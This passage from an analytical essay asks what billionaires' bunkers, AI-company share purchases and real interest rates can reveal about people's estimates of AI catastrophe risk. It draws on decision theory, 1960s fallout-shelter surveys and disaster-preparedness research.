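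Nobody has measured *s*, so its value is a guess. An owner might be on another continent when the disaster struck, or might lose control of the shelter. The BBC's reporter met a billionaire's former bodyguard who said the security team would first kill their boss and then take the bunker. That is a single anecdote, but an owner who took the possibility seriously would need a higher *p* to justify building. The relevant *s* is the owner's estimate, which outsiders don't know.

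*L* depends on what life would be like afterwards. Adhami and colleagues find that, by their formula, a year of life in the United States in 1820 was worth slightly less than 2 units. The column for *L* = 2 therefore roughly fits an owner who expects to emerge into a world that poor. If the shelter preserved a life of spending $1 billion a year, *L* would be about 15, and the floor for the $270 million estate would drop to 0.09%.

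*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) does a similar calculation for a whole country. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), where he teaches, that even a 1% chance of disaster justifies large measures, so people don't need to believe the chance is 90% before they act. His work is about how much people *should* spend, but it also implies that heavy spending doesn't show that the spender expects disaster.

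Jones's formula has the same weakness as the one for shelters, because a country's spending alone doesn't reveal its estimate of the risk. The formula multiplies the risk by the effectiveness of the spending and by the value of a remaining life, which he puts at 180 years' worth of consumption. Spending should be about 1.8% of consumption if the risk is 1% and the effectiveness is 0.01 (meaning that 1% more spending reduces the risk by 0.01% of its size), but also if the risk is 10% and the effectiveness is 0.001.

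### Pools, galleries and second homes

The cost *c* should include only what the owner pays for protection. If the owner of the $270 million estate would have paid $260 million for it as a family home, safety cost him $10 million and the floor falls from 0.27% to 0.01%. If he could resell it for what he paid, the floor is close to zero. Similarly, a $50,000 cellar that is also worth $40,000 to a household as a workshop implies a probability of only 4%.

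Much of what bunker companies sell has little to do with survival. Their shelters come with swimming pools, libraries, art galleries and gyms, according to Exame. The American company SAFE has announced an underground club called Aerie, a $300 million project with 625 members and suites of up to 1,858 square metres. People would presumably join it for the company and the prestige, as they do other expensive clubs. BBC Science Focus' *Here are the new luxury (and very weird) doomsday bunkers* describes designs with a ten-car garage or a moat of fire to keep out zombies, and a buyer who chooses the moat probably wants to impress his friends.

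Privacy and protection from intruders can matter as much to an owner as luxury. An outsider would have to subtract what these benefits are worth to the owner from the price before inferring anything about *p*, and nobody outside the family knows that amount.

### One shelter, several dangers

A building with its own water, power and food is useful in many disasters, so the owner adds up its benefits across all of them. If the dangers are rare enough that two are unlikely to strike together, buying makes sense when

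(*p*₁ × *s*₁ + *p*₂ × *s*₂ + *p*₃ × *s*₃ + …) × *L* > *c*/*W*

where each pair is the probability of one danger and the chance that the shelter would save the owner from it. A purchase reveals something about the total but nothing about how the owner divides it. The two owners in this made-up example have exactly the same reason to build, and the only difference is what they fear.

| Danger | Chance that the shelter saves the owner | First owner's probability | Second owner's probability |
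|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.2 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Pandemic | 0.3 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Unrest | 0.3 | 1% | 0% |
| AI catastrophe with survivors | 0.05 | 0% | 15% |
| Chance that the shelter saves the owner's life | | 1% | 1% |

An outsider who saw the two shelters could not tell which owner thought AI was harmless and which thought it had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

More familiar dangers can justify the purchase on their own. Jones gives a mortality rate of about 0.3% for Covid-19. With *s* at 0.1 and *L* at 5, an owner who expected one more pandemic that deadly would face a risk above the 0.27% needed to justify the $270 million estate. A healthy billionaire's risk of dying would be lower than average, but a remote estate would probably remove much more than a tenth of it.

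The survivalists' catch-all term "The Event" suggests that shelter owners often don't single out one danger. Attributing a shelter to AI requires a reason to think that the other dangers would not have been enough to motivate the owner.

### When nobody survives

If AI kills every human, including those in bunkers, the chance that a shelter saves its owner is zero, so *p* × *s* × *L* is zero whatever the value of *p*. The risk of extinction therefore gives people no reason to build a shelter, whether they consider extinction impossible or 90% likely. A high estimate doesn't make building a mistake either, because the money saved by not building would also be useless if everyone died, so the decision matters only if extinction doesn't happen. Altman said in 2023 that none of his structures would help if AGI went wrong.

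Decision theorists knew about this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Baccelli describes a man, Mr. Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks each outcome is equally likely, but money would mean nothing to him if she died. When someone offers him bets to find out what he thinks of her chances, he therefore puts all his money on her survival. An observer who assumes that he values money equally in both cases will wrongly conclude that he thinks the operation can't fail. Human extinction is an extreme version of this case, because nobody would be left to use the money.

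The difficulty also applies to disasters that people survive. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, shows that an observer can't identify someone's beliefs from their choices without assuming that outcomes are worth the same to that person whatever happens. An owner who thinks a disaster is 1% likely and values survival at 10 units will make the same decision as one who thinks it is 2% likely and values survival at 5. The floors in the earlier table depend on an assumed value of *L*, which an outsider can't check for any particular owner.

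Baccelli concludes that the only belief choices of this kind securely establish is that the event has *some* chance of happening. Baccelli (2019) is more hopeful in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, arguing that the problem affects some models of belief less than others. But a single purchase would be far too little data for any of them.

### AI disasters with survivors, and angry crowds

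Some owners may expect an AI catastrophe that a shelter could help them survive. Life.ru reports that AI companies have modelled a mass cyberattack that would disable the financial system, the internet, power stations and the water supply at once. A person with a well, solar panels and a year's food would be much safer than most people in the weeks after such an attack. An AI system could also help someone make a virus, and an isolated house would be useful then too.

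Fear of AI could lead a sensible person to build a shelter, for example to get through a cyberattack. But that shelter would show only that its owner gives some weight to cyberattacks, which are a catastrophic risk. The owner could still put the chance of extinction at one in a million. People's estimates of the two risks probably tend to go together, since those who take AI seriously as a danger may worry about both. Nobody has measured how closely, so one estimate is only a rough guide to the other.

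An owner who fears the "pitchforks" that job losses might bring could even have a low estimate of extinction risk. If he is certain that AI will stay under control and make him enormously rich, he has more reason to fear a mob than an owner who expects the technology to disappoint. His shelter would be a response to AI, but not evidence that he thinks AI will kill everyone.

Property abroad is also a hedge for someone whose fortune depends on AI companies. Suppose a man with $200 billion buys a $10 million farm in New Zealand, and a backlash against AI later wipes out everything else he owns except $1 million. The farm would then make him 11 times as rich, which under logarithmic utility is a gain of ln 11, or about 2.4 units. Buying it lowers his utility by only 0.00005 units. The purchase therefore makes sense if he thinks the chance of such a backlash is above about 0.002%, even if nobody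 threatens his life.

### How much an outsider should learn from one shelter

The strength of preparation as evidence can be measured by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 billionaires put the risk of extinction by 2050 at 10% or more, and that 60% of them have prepared for disaster in some way, as have 50% of the other 800. The likelihood ratio is then 60/50, or 1.2. Of the 520 billionaires who have prepared, 120 think the risk is that high, so learning that a particular billionaire has prepared raises the probability that he does from 20% to about 23%.

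The likelihood ratio here is 60/50, or 1.2. The percentages are invented, but in the example 52% of billionaires have prepared, which is close to Hoffman's guess of "fifty-plus percent" for Silicon Valley. The two groups also probably prepare at similar rates, because almost any billionaire can justify a shelter by the risk of war or disease alone. Whether he builds one probably depends more on his tastes, his family and what his friends have than on his view of AI.

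Owning a refuge would be weak evidence of worry if half of unworried billionaires also owned one. Even if every worried billionaire had a refuge, the likelihood ratio would be only 2, and learning that a billionaire owned one would raise the probability that they were worried from 20% to 33%. To raise it to 50%, worried billionaires would have to be four times as likely as the others to own one. This is impossible if the definition of a refuge is loose enough to include holiday homes and half of the others own one.

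A second property should count for less as evidence than the first. Besides the Hawaiian estate, Zuckerberg has bought 11 properties in Palo Alto and apparently added a large underground space there, which some neighbours call a bunker, according to the BBC. Someone who likes large basements will tend to build them wherever he lives, so the second project is mostly the same evidence as the first. An outsider could apply the factor of 1.2 twice, and arrive at 26%, only if the two projects were independent.

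### What would be better evidence

An outsider would learn more from a feature that is useful in an AI catastrophe and hardly anywhere else. Doors, pumps and radios that work without software might be an example, though they would also help in a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack. If 6% of billionaires worried about AI installed such equipment and only 1% of the others did, finding it would raise the probability that the owner is worried from 20% to 60%.

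Such a feature would still reveal little about how *high* the owner's estimate was. If someone with $200 billion spends an extra $2 million on equipment purely for an AI disaster, this implies only that he puts the probability of that disaster at 0.002% or more. Using the same values of *s* and *L*, a laboratory researcher with savings of $2 million who spends $200,000 on the same kind of equipment must put it at about 20% or more. Reporters who want to know what insiders believe would therefore learn more from what ordinary staff have bought than from what founders have bought.

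Billionaires can give up things that matter more to them than money. One who moved his family to a remote island for good would lose most of his friends and much of his influence. If this hurt him as much as losing 5% of his spending power, he would have to put the probability of disaster at about 10% to justify the move, far above the minimum needed to justify any purchase reported so far. But that 10% would cover all the disasters he had in mind, not just AI.

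The timing of purchases could also be informative. Suppose several people at an AI company saw alarming results in March and bought remote land in April, two months before the results became public. If equally rich people at other firms bought none, private information would be a likely explanation. The best-known purchases don't fit this pattern, since most began before ChatGPT was released. Future purchases will be hard to interpret because insiders tend to get rich at particular moments. If Anthropic's employees start buying land in New Zealand in 2027, for example, the obvious explanation will be that they had become able to sell their shares.

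An owner's stated motive is useful evidence when the owner had no reason to invent it. A private email asking an architect for protection against rogue AI would be much better evidence than a remark to a journalist ten years later. James Norris has said he fears AGI, which makes his sanctuary easier to interpret than Zuckerberg's shelter, despite Norris's business interest. But an owner who states a motive without giving a probability could put the risk at 1% or at 50%.

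Manski (2004) concludes in *Measuring Expectations* that economists should ask people for their probabilities. Despite problems with question wording, an owner's answers to a confidential survey would reveal far more about their estimate of the risk than the shelter alone does.

Tsakas suggests a cleverer way to learn beliefs from bets. In his example, a woman's husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. Her bets on his recovery would be misleading because money is worth more to her if he is well. But if he is in a trial that assigned him a new drug or a placebo by coin flip, she can bet on which he received. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which treatment he got, so those bets reveal what she believes. For example, she might put the chance that he got the drug at 75% if he recovers and at one third if he doesn't. Weighted by her estimate of his chance of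 recovery, these must average to the coin's 50%, so she must think that chance is 40% (0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33.3% = 50%).

In principle, an experimenter could use the same method to measure a billionaire's estimate of the risk of an AI disaster that leaves survivors. It can't work for extinction, because half of the bets would pay out only after everyone was dead.

### People without shelters

With the same illustrative numbers, the absence of a shelter is slightly more informative than a shelter about whether a billionaire is worried. Of the 1,000 billionaires, 80 who are worried and 400 who are not have made no preparations. Learning that someone is in this group should lower the probability that he is worried from 20% to 17%.

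In practice an outsider learns even less from finding no refuge, because people hide their preparations. If only one in five refuges becomes public, 88% of worried billionaires and 90% of the others will appear to have none. Finding no refuge then lowers the probability that a billionaire is worried only from 20% to 19.6%.

The model shows why the absence of a shelter is weak evidence that someone thinks the risk is low. If a person with $200 billion has not bought a $10 million shelter, the model, read literally with *s* at 0.1 and *L* at 5, implies that he puts the chance of all such disasters combined below 0.01%. It is hard to believe that anyone who lived through 2020 thinks that. He may never have considered the matter, or he may think a shelter wouldn't save him. He may also have no wish to outlive his friends and spend his last years underground, in which case *L* is close to zero.

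Modest spending doesn't show that an owner thinks the risk is low, either. In the model, an owner who thought disaster was 10% likely would be willing to give up almost 5% of his fortune for a one-in-ten chance of surviving it. For someone with $200 billion, that is nearly $10 billion, far more than any reported shelter has cost. But people don't pay more than the asking price just because they would be willing to. If $10 million buys most of the protection available, a billionaire who thinks disaster is likely and one who is only slightly worried will both spend $10 million.

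Someone who is sure that AI will either go well or kill everyone has no reason to prepare for AI, however frightened he is. If he wants to act on the danger, he will put his money and time into preventing the disaster, where they could affect whether he lives.

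## How well fear of disaster has predicted preparation in other cases

The likelihood ratio of 1.2 for billionaires' shelters came from made-up percentages, because nobody has asked billionaires with and without shelters the same questions. Researchers did ask ordinary Americans such questions in the early 1960s, when the government was urging families to build shelters against nuclear war. Their figures are good enough to calculate a real ratio.

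### Fallout shelters in 1961

In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President Kennedy called on Americans to protect their families. A home shelter was little use near an explosion, but concrete or earth could block the radiation from fallout, the radioactive dust that would settle over a much wider area. American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* explains that a family with a shelter and two weeks' provisions could well survive outside the target area.

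That December, researchers at Michigan State University organised a telephone survey of 3,514 adults in eight cities. The first report on it, *The Fallout Protection Booklet* (Berlo, Bettinghaus and colleagues, 1963), found that 34% thought a major war was likely and 62% thought it unlikely. The question didn't specify a nuclear war, but *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, found that most Americans assumed any major war would become one. CBS News has since claimed that a majority of Americans in 1961 expected nuclear war within five years, but it cites no poll, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the 34%.

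Only 1.4% of the people surveyed had a shelter. In a second report under the same title, Berlo (1963) compared them with everyone else.

| Belief in December 1961 | Had a shelter (1.4%) | Planned to build one (7%) | Had only considered it (40%) | Had not considered it (52%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A major war is likely | 43% | 38% | 37% | 31% |
| Bombs would fall on my community | 63% | 72% | 69% | 71% |
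| I could do something now to protect myself from fallout, even if bombs fell nearby | 69% | 57% | 40% | 26% |
| Shelters would give people beyond the blast at least some chance of escaping radiation sickness | 90% | 88% | 83% | 71% |

Shelter owners expected war somewhat more often than other people. Learning that someone owned a shelter would have raised the probability that they expected war from 34% to 43%, a likelihood ratio of (43/57) ÷ (34/66), or about 1.5. But the survey reached only about 49 owners, so the margin of error on the 43% is ±14 points, and there may have been no difference at all.

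Owning a shelter was much better evidence that someone believed in self-protection. Of the owners, 69% thought they could do something about fallout, compared with 36% of the whole sample, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. Building a shelter may have persuaded some owners that it would work. But 57% of people who had only planned a shelter also thought they could do something about fallout, compared with 26% of people who had never considered one. Those two groups differed far less in how likely they thought war was.

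Few people built fallout shelters, even among those who thought both that war was likely and that they could protect themselves from fallout. About 12% of people with an opinion held both beliefs. Even if every shelter owner had been in this group, more than four-fifths of the group would have had no shelter.

Most of the sample (76%) thought a shelter would give people beyond the blast at least some chance of avoiding radiation sickness, but 70% expected bombs to fall on their own community. Someone could therefore believe both that fallout shelters worked and that one in their own basement would be useless. Design Observer's *Better Homes & Bunkers* oversimplifies when it says Americans rejected shelters because they had no faith in them.

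### Who built shelters

Early in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, Columbia University researchers conducted 1,828 interviews in nine north-eastern communities. *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (Levine and Modell, 1964) reports that about a third of residents thought nuclear war was probable. In a national survey at the same time, 12% of people had done anything to prepare for an attack. Very few of that 12% had built a shelter, and most of the rest of them had chosen a part of the house to hide in, stored supplies, or both.

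The Columbia team also used building permits to find shelter owners, and interviewed people in 76 homes with shelters. The owners were usually richer and better educated than other citizens, and far more likely to own a detached house. They were also more inclined to think that individuals could do something about the threat of war, and that armed force was a legitimate tool of policy. Levine and Modell do not list a stronger expectation of war among the differences.

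Poorer and less educated people worried more about a nuclear attack and approved of shelters more, but they were the least able to build one. An observer who used shelters to measure fear would therefore have wrongly concluded that the rich were more frightened than the poor. The Christian Science Monitor's *A house for Dr. Strangelove* describes a survey in Northampton in which interest in shelters also fell as education and social class rose. Only one person in the sample had built a shelter.

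Fear had some effect on people's intentions. In the nine communities, 8% of residents were still seriously thinking of building, and another 11% had thought about it but changed their minds. Those still considering it were much gloomier about the chance of war, and most said the cost had stopped them so far. Those who had changed their minds cited the cost and the easing of world tensions about equally often.

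A national survey in the summer of 1963 found that 2.2% of Americans had set up a shelter. *Some Public Views on Civil Defense Programs* (Nehnevajsa, Brodie and colleagues, 1964) reports figures of 2.6% for homeowners and 1.5% for renters, and 3% for people with combat experience and 1.5% for those without. Eight of the 191 professionals in the sample had shelters, but only one of the 178 managers, officials and business owners did, although many of them could presumably have afforded one. The whole survey included only 31 shelter owners, so any of these gaps could be partly due to chance.

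Many of the shelters were built half-heartedly. Levine and Modell report that a quarter cost less than $100 and that only half met the government's structural standards. Among the 76 homes, 13 shelters had a ventilator and eight had a radiation detector. More contained comfort supplies than drinking water. Few owners were very confident that their shelter would save them. A radiation detector has little use outside a nuclear war, so the eight owners who had one probably took the danger more seriously than the others.

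### Boom and bust

Shelter sales are another test, because fear of war rose and fell quickly in those years. Demand jumped after Kennedy's speech, so a sudden fright can make people prepare. *The Struggle to Sell Survival* (Bishop, 2019) reports that in October 1961 one Boston contractor turned away orders from "panicky citizens" who wanted shelters the next day.

A year later, the Cuban missile crisis gave Americans even more reason to buy shelters, but at least one dealer found no buyers. The day after Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, the dealer, who worked in Detroit, put his model shelter on a truck, took $100 off the price and displayed it in car parks and shopping centres. He eventually gave it away. This is one salesman's story, and a kit that took weeks to assemble was little use in a crisis that might end in days. But his team had also failed to sell a single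 shelter before the crisis, even with a $100 commission on each sale.

Bishop argues that buyers had stopped trusting shelters and the people selling them. Salesmen had posed as civil defence officials, a magazine reported that an inspector had called one $5,000 shelter a "potential tomb", and the Federal Trade Commission had tightened its advertising rules. An estimated 600 shelter companies went bankrupt.

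The historian Kenneth Rose, in *One Nation Underground* (2001), also found it striking how few Americans built shelters. *Fallout Shelters*, a set of Susquehanna University course notes on the book, gives his explanations for the low number. They include the expense, the uselessness of fallout shelters against blast and heat, and the easing of tensions after the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Only the last is about how likely people thought war was.

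### Floods and earthquakes

Nuclear war never came, so shelter owners could not learn from experience whether their precautions worked. Floods happen often enough for people to learn, but the link between fear and preparation is weak there too. Bubeck and colleagues (2012) concluded in *A Review of Risk Perceptions and Other Factors that Influence Flood Mitigation Behavior* that studies hardly ever observe the expected link between how much risk householders perceive and what they do about it. They added that neither theory nor evidence supports the usual focus on risk perception as a way to explain or encourage flood precautions.

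They explain this partly with protection motivation theory, which divides the decision to prepare into two judgements. In threat appraisal, people consider how likely the disaster is and how bad it would be. In coping appraisal, they consider whether a precaution would work, whether they could carry it out, and how much money and effort it would take. People who see a high threat act only if their coping appraisal is also favourable. Otherwise they tend to deny the danger, hope for the best or resign themselves to it. The Michigan State results fit this well, since shelter owners stood out much more for their belief in self-protection than for their expectation of war.

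In 2013 Gisela Wachinger and colleagues reviewed research on a wider range of natural hazards, including earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and wildfires. They found that people who see a high risk often make no preparations, and called this the risk perception paradox. They suggested three explanations. Some people accept the danger because they value what comes with it, such as a house by a river. Others expect someone else to deal with it. Others lack the means to prepare, such as a tenant who fears earthquakes but can't bolt her landlord's building to its foundations.

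Trust in the authorities can therefore reduce preparation. A family that trusts the public flood defences has less reason to buy its own barrier, even if it knows the river is dangerous. Trust may also have discouraged people from building their own fallout shelters. In the nine north-eastern communities, 71% of residents thought the United States could successfully defend itself against a nuclear missile attack, and most seemed to regard shelters as the government's responsibility. But trust can also increase preparation when the authorities recommend it.

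Past experience predicts preparation more consistently. In most of the flood studies that Bubeck and colleagues examined, people who had suffered a flood had prepared more. But a flooded household learns that the danger is real, finds out which precautions would have helped, and may receive insurance money just when it has to rebuild anyway. Its extra precautions therefore don't show that it now thinks another flood is more likely.

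### Why people who have prepared may seem unafraid

Most of these studies are cross-sectional, meaning researchers question people once, after some have already prepared. This can hide a strong effect of fear. Suppose 100 households by a river are worried about flood damage and another 100 are not. Sixty of the worried households and 20 of the others buy barriers, so worry triples the chance of buying. If the barriers then reassure 40 of the worried buyers, a later survey would count those 40 as unworried.

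A researcher who surveys the households afterwards will find that 20 of the 80 with barriers are worried (25%), compared with 40 of the 120 without barriers (33%). She could easily conclude that fear discourages people from preparing. To avoid this mistake, she would have to question the same households before and after they bought barriers, or ask how much damage they would expect *without* the barrier. Bubeck and colleagues complain that researchers have rarely allowed for this.

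The shelter surveys show signs of the same effect. Only 31% of owners thought that explosions elsewhere would kill or injure them by blast, compared with 48% of people who had never considered a shelter. Owners' answers about the likelihood of war are less open to this problem, because having a shelter does not make war less likely.

Building a shelter may instead have made war seem more likely, since the work gave people time to think about it. Solomon (1963), a psychologist, told a congressional subcommittee that merely being involved in a shelter programme might increase people's belief that war was imminent. If he was right, some owners began to expect war only after they had started building, and the likelihood ratio of 1.5 overstates how far fear led people to build.

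Something closer to a before-and-after test came in November 1983, when an American television network showed *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear war. Fiske reports that people thought about nuclear war more for several weeks, whether or not they had watched. They also became more pessimistic about shelters, food and their own chances, and had less desire to survive. Some contacted anti-nuclear groups, mostly to ask for information. A more frightening picture of a disaster can therefore weaken the case for a shelter by making survival look less likely and less attractive.

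### Survivalists and preppers

Two small groups of Americans acted on the threat of nuclear war in the 1980s. Anti-nuclear activists wrote to politicians and gave money to campaigns. Survivalists built shelters, stored food and planned escape routes. Both groups rated nuclear war as relatively probable in some of the studies Fiske reviewed, though other studies had conflicting results. The activists thought people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one, while the survivalists thought people could survive one but not prevent it.

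The survivalists also reported little worry, so it would have been wrong to take their shelters as a sign of terror. Their supplies may have reassured them, as the barriers did in the flood example, or calm people may be more willing to plan for a catastrophe.

Later researchers spent time with preppers, people who regularly store supplies and learn skills for emergencies. Michael Mills, of the University of Kent, interviewed 39 of them in 18 American states. Most were preparing for a range of possible emergencies, many familiar from the news and government advice, and were not convinced that any particular disaster was coming.

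Bradley Garrett, who visited bunker builders in several countries for his 2020 book *Bunker*, distinguishes fear from dread. Fear is of something specific, such as a flood or a war, while dread is a general sense that something will go wrong. A person who builds a bunker out of dread may not have estimated the probability of any particular disaster, in which case an outsider could not infer an estimate of AI risk from the bunker.

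Preppers may also enjoy the hobby or the company of other preppers, or like to think they can look after their families. Sam Altman likewise said he kept his supplies for fun. Neither Mills nor Garrett studied a random sample of preppers, so their work can't show how common each motive is.

### What carries over to billionaires

The finding about self-protection, which the flood research supports, is probably the most useful one for judging a billionaire's bunker. Like a shelter in 1961, the bunker is better evidence that its owner thinks he could survive a disaster than that he thinks one is likely.

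The results on cost apply much less well to the very rich. Many frightened Americans couldn't afford a shelter in 1961, but a frightened billionaire can buy one at any time. This could strengthen the link between fear and preparation, but wealth also makes it easier for unworried people to buy shelters. In the Columbia study, more than half of the residents said they would definitely or probably build a shelter if they had the money or the space, although only about a third thought war was probable. At least a quarter of those who did not think war probable must therefore have given that answer. People exaggerate what they would do in hypothetical cases, but the answers support the earlier calculation that a purchase reveals little when the buyer hardly notices the price.

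People also built fallout shelters for one main purpose, to survive nuclear war. Yet when researchers asked about war, knowing that someone owned a shelter raised the probability that they expected war by only nine percentage points. A remote estate is useful in many disasters, so it should be even weaker evidence of its owner's view of any one of them.

The householders of the 1960s also made their own decisions. Nearly all the builders in the Columbia study said their families had agreed to the shelter, and some had only cleared out a cellar. A billionaire, by contrast, may employ a head of security who recommends a safe room for every client, an architect who adds a bunker because the last client had one, and an office that pays the bills. The shelter may then reflect the security chief's view of the kidnapping risk, and the owner may not have been thinking about AI when he approved the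 plans.

No published study appears to have measured both beliefs and preparations among the very rich. The 1963 national survey came closest, but its top income group was people earning $15,000 a year or more, roughly $160,000 in today's money. Three of the 76 people in that group had a shelter.

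## What investments, prices, bets and company decisions reveal

The people who run and fund AI companies have put far more money into AI than into shelters. Critics often take this as proof that these people don't believe their own warnings, arguing that nobody would build something they seriously thought might kill them and their children. The judge in Musk's case against OpenAI made a similar point about Musk.

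### Building despite the danger

The critics' argument assumes that a company could remove much of the danger by stopping. Suppose five companies are racing to build superintelligence, and the head of one puts the risk of extinction at 20% if all five continue. If her company closed, its staff and customers would move to the other four, and she thinks the risk would fall only to 19.5%. If she considers her rivals reckless, she may expect it to rise to 21%. In that case she would keep building even if she cared only about survival. She might also think the risk would drop to 2% if all five stopped, so she could sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to go first.

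An investor has even less influence. If someone declines to buy $10,000 of Anthropic's shares, another buyer takes them and the company trains the same models.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) shows that if a dangerous technology already exists, faster progress can reduce the total risk, because it brings protective inventions sooner and makes society rich enough to pay for safety. The model is about technology in general, so it doesn't show that faster AI development would be safer. But a person who accepts the reasoning could believe AI is dangerous and build it to reduce the risk.

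An executive who cared only about money could publicly give the same defence as one trying to save the world. The earlier calculation for shelters valued a year of life at about 5 units, on a scale where a 1% rise in wealth is worth about 0.01. If closing the company would cut the risk from 20% to 19.5%, the extra half a percentage point of survival would be worth 0.025 units to the executive, and she would give it up for a gain of about 3% in her fortune. Founders of successful AI companies have gained far more than that. A selfish founder could therefore keep building while believing that her own company made everyone's death more likely.

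The defence is also weaker for a leading company, because its withdrawal might slow the others. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety concerns, and the two companies have competed closely since Anthropic launched Claude in 2023, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Each can now point to the other as a reason to hurry. But Anthropic's founders can't easily blame their shareholders. A single share they control carries 50.1% of the stockholder vote, and a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

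The two motives should lead to different behaviour when a company's rivals would have to stop too. An executive who builds only because others do should welcome a rule that binds everyone. Amodei has asked the whole industry to slow down, which is some evidence in his favour. But an executive who doubts that such a rule will pass loses little by asking for it, and one whose company is already ahead might gain from the rule.

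### Demand for Anthropic's shares

Share prices are an even worse guide to fear of extinction, because shares pay nobody if everyone dies. An investor choosing between Anthropic's shares and government bonds only needs to compare their returns if humanity survives. Suppose she expects that, in that case, $83 of shares would grow to an average of $200 over ten years, and $83 of bonds would grow to $120. If she puts the risk of extinction at 1%, her expected payoffs are $198 and $119. At 50%, they are $100 and $60. The expected payoff from the shares is two-thirds higher in both cases, so she makes the same choice.

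In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) generalize this result. If two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on investors' beliefs about futures in which money is still worth having.

Extinction risk can still affect a share price indirectly. An investor who thinks humanity will survive only if governments shut down the most advanced laboratories should pay very little for Anthropic shares, because the company will have lost its main business in any future where she is alive to collect the returns. Another investor with the same estimate of extinction risk might think survival depends on careful companies winning the AI race, and she should pay more. Their bids would reveal how they expect humanity to survive, but not how likely they think survival is.

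Investors could have read Anthropic's warning about existential risk before they ordered its shares in November 2026. They asked for about six times as many shares as were available, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed*. The final price of $83 was above the company's planned range of $70 to $78, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others were to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. At the end of the first day the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, even though the wider market had fallen by more than 2%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

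This demand has ordinary explanations. Anthropic's revenue reached about $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company sold only about 6% of itself, so the shares were scarce, and investors who expect to receive fewer shares than they request have a reason to request more than they want. Some buying after a listing is also automatic. MarketPulse's *Anthropic’s IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters estimate that index funds could eventually need about $19 billion of the shares.

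Some buyers of AI shares may have been worried about AI. Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve, wondered whether AI would take his job and reasoned that technology shares would probably rise if it did, so owning them would partly protect him. Shares would not protect him against extinction, but his reasoning shows how someone who fears AI can end up owning AI shares.

The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, worth about $1.9 billion at $83 each. The sales don't show whether they expected the world to end, which would be a reason to turn shares into money they could use soon. They could also have sold because most of their wealth was in one company and they wanted to spend some of it, for example on a house.

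Share prices are more informative about disasters that leave survivors, because investors would be left holding shares in a ruined company. If investors began to think there was a 10% chance of an accident that would bankrupt Anthropic, its share price should fall by roughly 10%. An outsider would still struggle to distinguish that fear from doubts about revenue or the cost of chips.

### The interest-rate test

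Extinction risk should affect whether people spend money now or save it for later, and *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes a test based on this. A lender who expects everyone to be dead in ten years has no reason to make a loan due after that, and a borrower who expects the same will happily promise to repay one. If many people expected this, fewer would save, more would want to borrow, and interest rates would rise.

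With extinction as a separate term, a standard equation for the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*

Here *ρ* is people's ordinary impatience, *δ* is the annual probability of extinction, *g* is expected consumption growth, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Growth raises the rate because people who expect to be much richer later want to spend some of that money today.

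A 10% risk of extinction over ten years means that (1 − *δ*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *δ* is about 1% a year, which adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. The examples below use *ρ* = 1% and *θ* = 1.

| What investors expect | *ρ* | *δ* | *θg* | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth and no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| The same growth and a 10% risk of extinction over ten years | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
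| Slightly faster growth and no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| AI that makes consumption grow by 30% a year | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |

The second and third rows have the same interest rate, so the rate alone can't show whether investors fear extinction or expect a mild boom. *Pricing Transformative AI*, the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, makes the same point about two extremes. Money loses its value if everyone is dead ("doom") or has unlimited wealth ("bliss"), so prices can't distinguish between the two.

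A low interest rate is easier to interpret than a high one, because it suggests that investors expect neither rapid growth from AI nor extinction. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published this argument online, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either markets were badly wrong or transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) was unlikely within that time.

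The test can only detect a large risk in the near future. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within ten years would add at least a percentage point to interest rates if every investor shared it. But many AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave 5% for extinction or disempowerment within a century, which comes to about 0.05 percentage points a year. Nobody knows *ρ*, *θ* and *g* precisely enough to detect an effect that small.

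### Evidence that beliefs affect interest rates

Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of the equation by comparing real interest rates with professional growth forecasts in many countries. When they measured real rates with bonds whose payments rise with inflation, an extra percentage point of expected annual growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger set of countries, they had to estimate real rates by subtracting inflation forecasts from ordinary interest rates. There, an extra point of expected growth went with a real rate only about 0.2 points higher, and expected growth explained just 1% of the differences in rates. So growth appears to matter, but other influences are much stronger.

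The extinction part of the argument relies on research into how people save when they expect to live longer. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Most of this evidence is about individual deaths, which, unlike extinction, leave heirs and a working economy behind.

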